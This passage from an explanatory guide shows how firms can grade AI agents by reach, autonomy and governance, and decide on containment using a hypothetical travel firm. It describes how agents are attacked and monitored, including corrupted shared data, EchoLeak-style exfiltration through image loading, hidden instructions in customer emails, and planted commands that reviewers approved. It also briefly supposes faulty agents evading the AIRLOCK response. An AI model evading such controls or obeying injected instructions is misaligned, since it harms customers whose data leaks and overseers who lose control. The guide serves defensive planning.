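The agents in those 54 runs were scripted programs. Zhan and colleagues also tested language models, in 161 runs of a system that prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. In every run where they corrupted a booking, the model that read it accepted the mistake. AIRLOCK prevented all wrong actions after the alert. When the fault began with the agent that planned the whole day, pausing the affected agents left a connected assistant unable to answer any of its six questions. The finer method let it answer five correctly.

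In the main comparisons, the researchers triggered the alert themselves and gave AIRLOCK the fault's starting point, which a real firm would have to find for itself. AIRLOCK also assumes that the faulty agents don't try to evade it, which agents in the Hugging Face attack might have done. No response helps unless someone uses it, and OpenAI let the test continue after an alert on 27 June.

The prototype can't yet handle a large organisation. When the researchers spread 63 agents across 63 simulated sites, its central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm. A system for 1,200 agents would have to divide that record among several computers.

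The travel firm has only a few agents, so it could start with the crude method of blocking all protected outputs. One switch, outside the agents' control, would stop every agent from paying, cancelling, deleting or sending anything. The agents could still read and draft while staff looked for the cause. Work would halt for a few hours, but staff could use the switch without knowing which agent was at fault.

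Staff have to correct the shared notes before turning the outputs back on. In a smart-home service that Zhan and colleagues tested, a bad schedule had entered the assistant's memory before the later alerts. AIRLOCK stopped the wrong commands, but it doesn't repair memory, so the assistant still gave no correct answers. The travel firm should restore its notes to how they were before the false cancellation notice, or the hotel agent will read the notice again and release more rooms.

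## By the end of 2026: how published scales grade agents, and how to place one

The travel firm now has agents in several of the eight categories, but a supplier or auditor may grade the same agents on a different scale. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, grades agents by what they may do without approval. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University grades them by the user's role, and the Australian government's report on multi-agent systems grades groups of agents by who governs them. An agent can score high on one scale and low on another, so a grade is only useful to someone who knows what the scale measures.

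### AWS's four scopes

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes, each with the example of an assistant that arranges meetings.

- **Scope 1, no agency:** A person asks when everyone is free. The assistant searches the calendars and suggests times, but can't book anything.
- **Scope 2, prescribed agency:** The assistant prepares the invitations and sends them only after a person approves.
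- **Scope 3, supervised agency:** A person asks for a meeting, and the assistant books it without further approval.
- **Scope 4, full agency:** The assistant finds in some meeting notes that people agreed to meet next week, and sends the invitations without anyone asking.

In scope 1 the assistant can't send invitations. In scopes 2, 3 and 4 it can send the same invitations, and only the person's involvement changes. The scale therefore separates scope 1 from scope 2 by reach, and scopes 2, 3 and 4 from each other by autonomy.

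AWS also lists six areas where security controls should get stronger as the scope rises: identity, stored data and memory, logging, guardrails on the agent, operating boundaries, and coordination with other systems. For identity, AWS considers a basic login and a read-only service account sufficient in the lower scopes, but at the travel firm that service account could open all 40,000 customer records. For boundaries, AWS suggests fixed limits in the lower scopes. In the higher scopes it allows limits that adjust themselves, which protect the firm only if the agent can't influence the adjustment.

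### Five levels of autonomy

The Knight Institute paper *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. It describes one agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping the model, tools and research task the same.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and asks the agent for help |
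| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the plan and the tasks, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and approves important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can press an emergency off switch |

These levels don't measure reach. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can use only a calculator runs all day without supervision. It has high autonomy but can do very little.

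The paper proposes finding an agent's level by first running it on test tasks without human help. Testers then add more help each round until the agent succeeds often enough, and the least help it needs determines its level. The travel firm could use a small version of this test to check a supplier's claim that an agent always consults a clerk.

A low level doesn't guarantee safety. The paper points out that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved even a dangerous command.

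### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by how much governance the agents are guaranteed to share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

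The tier determines who can fix a problem. If the travel firm's hotel agent misbehaves, the firm can switch it off. If a hotel chain's agent misbehaves in a shared booking marketplace, the firm can only use the remedies the rules provide. On the open internet, the firm may not know whose agent it is dealing with.

### How the scales compare

None of the three scales follows the eight categories, so the matches below are approximate.

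| Category | AWS scope | Autonomy level | Australian tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text-only | 1 | Any | No match |
| 2. Read-only | 1 if a person starts each task; otherwise no match | Any | No match |
| 3. Write-capable | 2, 3 or 4 | Any | No match |
| 4. Command-executing | 2, 3 or 4 | Any | No match |
| 5. Networked | 1 if it only fetches pages for a person; otherwise usually 2, 3 or 4 | Any | Federated or open if it deals with other organisations' agents; otherwise no match |
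| 6. Tool-connected | 1 if its tools only read for a person; otherwise usually 2, 3 or 4 | Any | Federated or open if it deals with other organisations' agents; otherwise no match |
| 7. Production-connected | 2, 3 or 4 | Any | No match |
| 8. Organisation-wide | 2, 3 or 4 | Any | Singular if it works with the firm's other agents |

"No match" in the last column applies only to an agent working alone, because Reid and colleagues study only interactions between agents. Two read-only agents in one firm would also come under singular governance.

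The widest of the eight categories is the whole organisation, so none covers a marketplace or the open internet. A firm whose agents deal with outside agents should record the Australian tier as well as the category.

### The objection to a single ladder

Huang disputes AWS's label for read-only agents and also objects more broadly that its matrix uses one scale for both what an agent may do and how independently it does it. Huang's fraud monitor, which only reads but starts its own work, doesn't fit any scope well. Scope 1 requires a person to start the task. Scope 4 allows agents that start themselves, but calls for the strongest controls because AWS expects those agents to make changes.

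Huang instead proposes a grid of nine cells, with access (read, write or both) on one axis and autonomy (low, medium or high) on the other. This lets a firm change either one separately. In Huang's sample schedule, an agent only reads for the first year while its autonomy increases, and then gains permission to write under closer supervision.

One cell can still hide important differences. Huang describes an agent that manages settings in development, staging and production systems. It can freely change development and test systems but needs a person's approval to change production. Huang gives it a single grade of write access with medium autonomy, although its autonomy is high in development and test and low in production. Grading each environment separately would be more useful.

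The eight categories leave out autonomy, so they avoid the mixture Huang describes. But they rank agents partly by the kind of action, partly by the route it takes and partly by the system it affects, and no single quantity rises steadily from category 1 to category 8.

Two of the travel firm's assistants show the difficulty. The records assistant can open all 40,000 customer records and fetch web pages, so clerks can compare a refund request with an airline's notices. The drafts assistant can edit only the 500 letters in one folder and has no network connection. A failure of the records assistant could be far worse, because nobody can take back leaked records.

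AWS's matrix puts the records assistant in scope 1 and the drafts assistant in scope 2 or above. If both have low autonomy, Huang's risk score is 1 for the records assistant and 3 for the drafts assistant. Both scales rank the records assistant lower, even though it is the more dangerous of the two.

The eight categories place this pair correctly, with the records assistant in category 5 and the drafts assistant in category 3, but only because the records assistant has a web connection. Without it, the records assistant would fall to category 2, even though it could still expose thousands of customers' data if the chat window loaded an image from an outside server, as in EchoLeak.

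### A minimum for each category, and a profile

Using the category only to set the minimum containment answers this objection. An agent needs the minimum for every kind of reach it has, not only the highest.

| Category | Minimum containment |
|---|---|
| 1. Text-only | A check between its answer and any costly action |
| 2. Read-only | Only the records that the person asking may open; no automatic loading of outside images |
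| 3. Write-capable | One folder, with earlier versions stored where the agent can't change them |
| 4. Command-executing | A container, sandbox or virtual machine with no saved passwords inside |
| 5. Networked | No outbound connections except to a short list, enforced outside the agent |
| 6. Tool-connected | A list of permitted tools, with narrow tokens that expire quickly |
| 7. Production-connected | Separate test and live logins, delayed deletion, and backups out of reach |
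| 8. Organisation-wide | A separate identity for each agent, and one switch that stops them all from acting |

A profile then shows where the firm needs more than the minimum. It records how many people and systems the agent can affect, how many steps the agent takes before a person checks its work, and how quickly and completely the firm can undo the agent's worst action.

Past incidents offer a rough test of this approach. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, so its owner might have put it in category 4. Even that category's minimum requirements would have kept the Railway token out of the agent's reach. If the owner had found the token and realised what it could do, the agent would have moved to category 7, which requires backups that the token can't delete.

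The gym case is harder. A profile would have flagged removing another member, because the agent couldn't undo it. But a profile can only include permissions that someone knows about, and Andrew had no reason to think his login could remove anyone else. He couldn't have checked without testing someone else's system.

This test is also too easy because the table of minimum containment draws on the same incidents. A fairer test would record the grades of many agents first and then see which ones cause trouble.

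### When only prevention is enough

The three parts of the profile closely match a method from bank regulation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proposes that firms keep a register of their agents and grade each by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

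**Autonomy** is the number of steps an agent takes between human checks. If each step has a small chance h of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. If h is 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 1.2 per cent over 12 steps and 2.4 per cent over 24. By Nagaraj and Lee's own formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the risk, although they write that it more than doubles it.

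**Reversibility** is the chance of noticing the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. If these chances are 90 and 80 per cent, the firm repairs 72 per cent of the damage on average.

**Blast radius** includes permissions that the agent doesn't normally use.

Multiplying the average of each factor underestimates the harm, because one attack can worsen all three by making harmful actions more likely, hiding them from monitoring and gaining further access. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, multiplying the averages predicted a loss of $838 per customer session, while the true average was $1,775. A firm should therefore grade an agent on how it would behave during an attack rather than on an ordinary day.

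Their main argument is that detection and recovery can't be enough when an agent could cause harm that no one can undo and that exceeds what the firm is willing to accept. The firm then needs a preventive boundary, which means taking the permission away from the agent or moving the action to a separate process with its own approval.

Suppose a leak of all the travel firm's customer records costs at least 400,000 euros and happens in one session in 10,000. The firm wants the average loss in its worst 1 per cent of sessions to stay below 1,000 euros.

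1. Assume that monitoring, review and recovery remove every other kind of loss.
2. The leaks remain, because the argument assumes that these controls can't stop or undo them.
3. The worst 1 per cent of sessions include all the leaks, so one in 100 of those sessions has a leak.
4. The average loss in those sessions is therefore at least 400,000 ÷ 100, or 4,000 euros.

More monitoring can't bring 4,000 euros below 1,000, so the firm has to make the leak impossible or much less likely. The general rule is:

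lowest possible average loss in the worst cases = smallest cost of the irreversible event × (chance of the event ÷ share of cases counted as worst)

The fraction in brackets can't be more than 1. If the result is above the firm's limit, the firm needs a preventive boundary.

The proof assumes that losses add up, that each extra unit of an ordinary control removes the same proportion of the remaining reversible harm, and that every irreversible event causes at least a known minimum loss. It also assumes that the firm judges its risk by the average of its worst cases, over a limited set of attack scenarios. The most important assumption is that only prevention affects irreversible actions.

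The argument depends mostly on that last assumption, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. If review can block some of the irreversible actions, the lowest possible loss falls by the same share. The firm's 4,000 euros would fall only to about 3,460 if reviewers blocked 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, but to 440 if a checker blocked 89 per cent, as Anthropic's did. At 440 euros, the argument would no longer prove that the firm needs a boundary. Those rates come from one experiment with planted commands, and a real attacker would try to word the request to pass review.

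Even good review may let through many harmful actions when an agent runs often. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, reviewers stopped 90 per cent of the harmful actions they examined, yet an irreversible action still got through in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions. At 600 sessions a day, that would happen in about 145 sessions a year. Nagaraj and Lee chose all the numbers for illustration, so the simulation shows how small rates add up but doesn't predict what would happen at a real firm.

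### Low-risk tasks only, or wide access inside boundaries

Six government agencies, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say no agent should have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped before giving it to an agent.

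Anthropic, which sees a growing cost in not using agents, favours wide access where firm boundaries limit the damage.

Anthropic has a reason to favour wider use of agents because it sells them, while a security agency may prefer caution because it is more likely to be criticised for a breach than for forgoing work that agents could have done. Neither offers a controlled comparison of firms that followed its advice with firms that didn't.

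They agree on many points, and Anthropic refers its readers to the agencies' guidance. The agencies accept that access can grow in stages if testing supports it. They recommend classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that can refund one booking, up to 100 euros, might count as low-risk under this method even though it works in a live system.

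The agencies and Anthropic disagree mainly about sensitive data. The records assistant handles passport details, so under the agencies' advice the travel firm shouldn't use it at all. Anthropic would ask whether the firm can limit what a failure exposes.

The agencies' advice is the better default for a firm with nobody to test its controls. Even Anthropic, which has its own security engineers, built a proxy that let files out through an approved address. A firm that can test its controls has good reason to give an agent wider access when it can undo the results. It should be much stricter when the agent could cause customers irreversible harm, because they bear much of the harm and didn't choose the agent.

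### Placing the two assistants

The travel firm can grade any agent in six steps.

1. **List every credential, route and tool.** Someone should use the agent's own account to see what it can open, and search its files for saved keys. The records assistant has a shared login to 40,000 records and an open route to the web. The drafts assistant can write to one folder and supposedly has no connection. Staff should confirm this by trying to open an outside page from its machine.

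2. **Find the worst reachable action.** Staff should assume that the agent ignores its instructions and that people approve everything. The records assistant could send all 40,000 records to a stranger in perhaps 20 seconds. The drafts assistant could blank all 500 letters, but a clerk would notice. It would be worse if it replaced the firm's phone number with a fraudster's in five of them, because a clerk might send those.

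3. **Check combinations.** The records assistant has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The drafts assistant has no route out of its own, but it reads text from customers' emails, and clerks send out what it writes. A hidden instruction could make it copy one customer's details into another's letter. Staff should also look for links between agents, such as a shared folder or a shared model. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, 256 agents needed a safety margin of $153 each if they failed independently, but $782 each if they shared a model.

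4. **Check reversibility.** Staff should restore the 500 drafts from the previous day's versions and time how long it takes. They can't recall a letter after a clerk has posted it, and they can't undo a leak of customer records at all.

5. **Assign the category and write the profile.** The records assistant starts in category 5 and the drafts assistant in category 3. A leak of all 40,000 records is irreversible and more than the firm will accept, so the records assistant needs a preventive boundary. The firm removes its web connection and replaces the shared login with that of the clerk who is asking. A separate agent with no customer data can read the airlines' notices.

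| | Records assistant, before | Records assistant, after | Drafts assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Reach | 40,000 records and any website | 2,000 records | 500 drafts |
| Autonomy | A clerk starts each search | A clerk starts each search | Runs overnight; a clerk reads each letter before sending it |
| Reversibility | None for a leak | None for a leak | Minutes, until a clerk sends the letter |

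After the change, the records assistant is in a lower category than the drafts assistant. The firm should still monitor the records assistant more closely, because a leak of 2,000 records could not be undone.

6. **Repeat after every change.** *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. A new tool or a new working environment can invalidate the certificate, and a firm's own grades should expire in the same way. If the travel firm lets the drafts assistant send email, it moves to category 6 and could send 500 wrong letters before anyone reads them. Nagaraj and Lee also recommend a new review whenever the underlying model changes, because the same tools may then carry different risks. Since a remote tool can change without the firm's knowledge, the firm should also set a date for the next review, even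 if it plans no changes.
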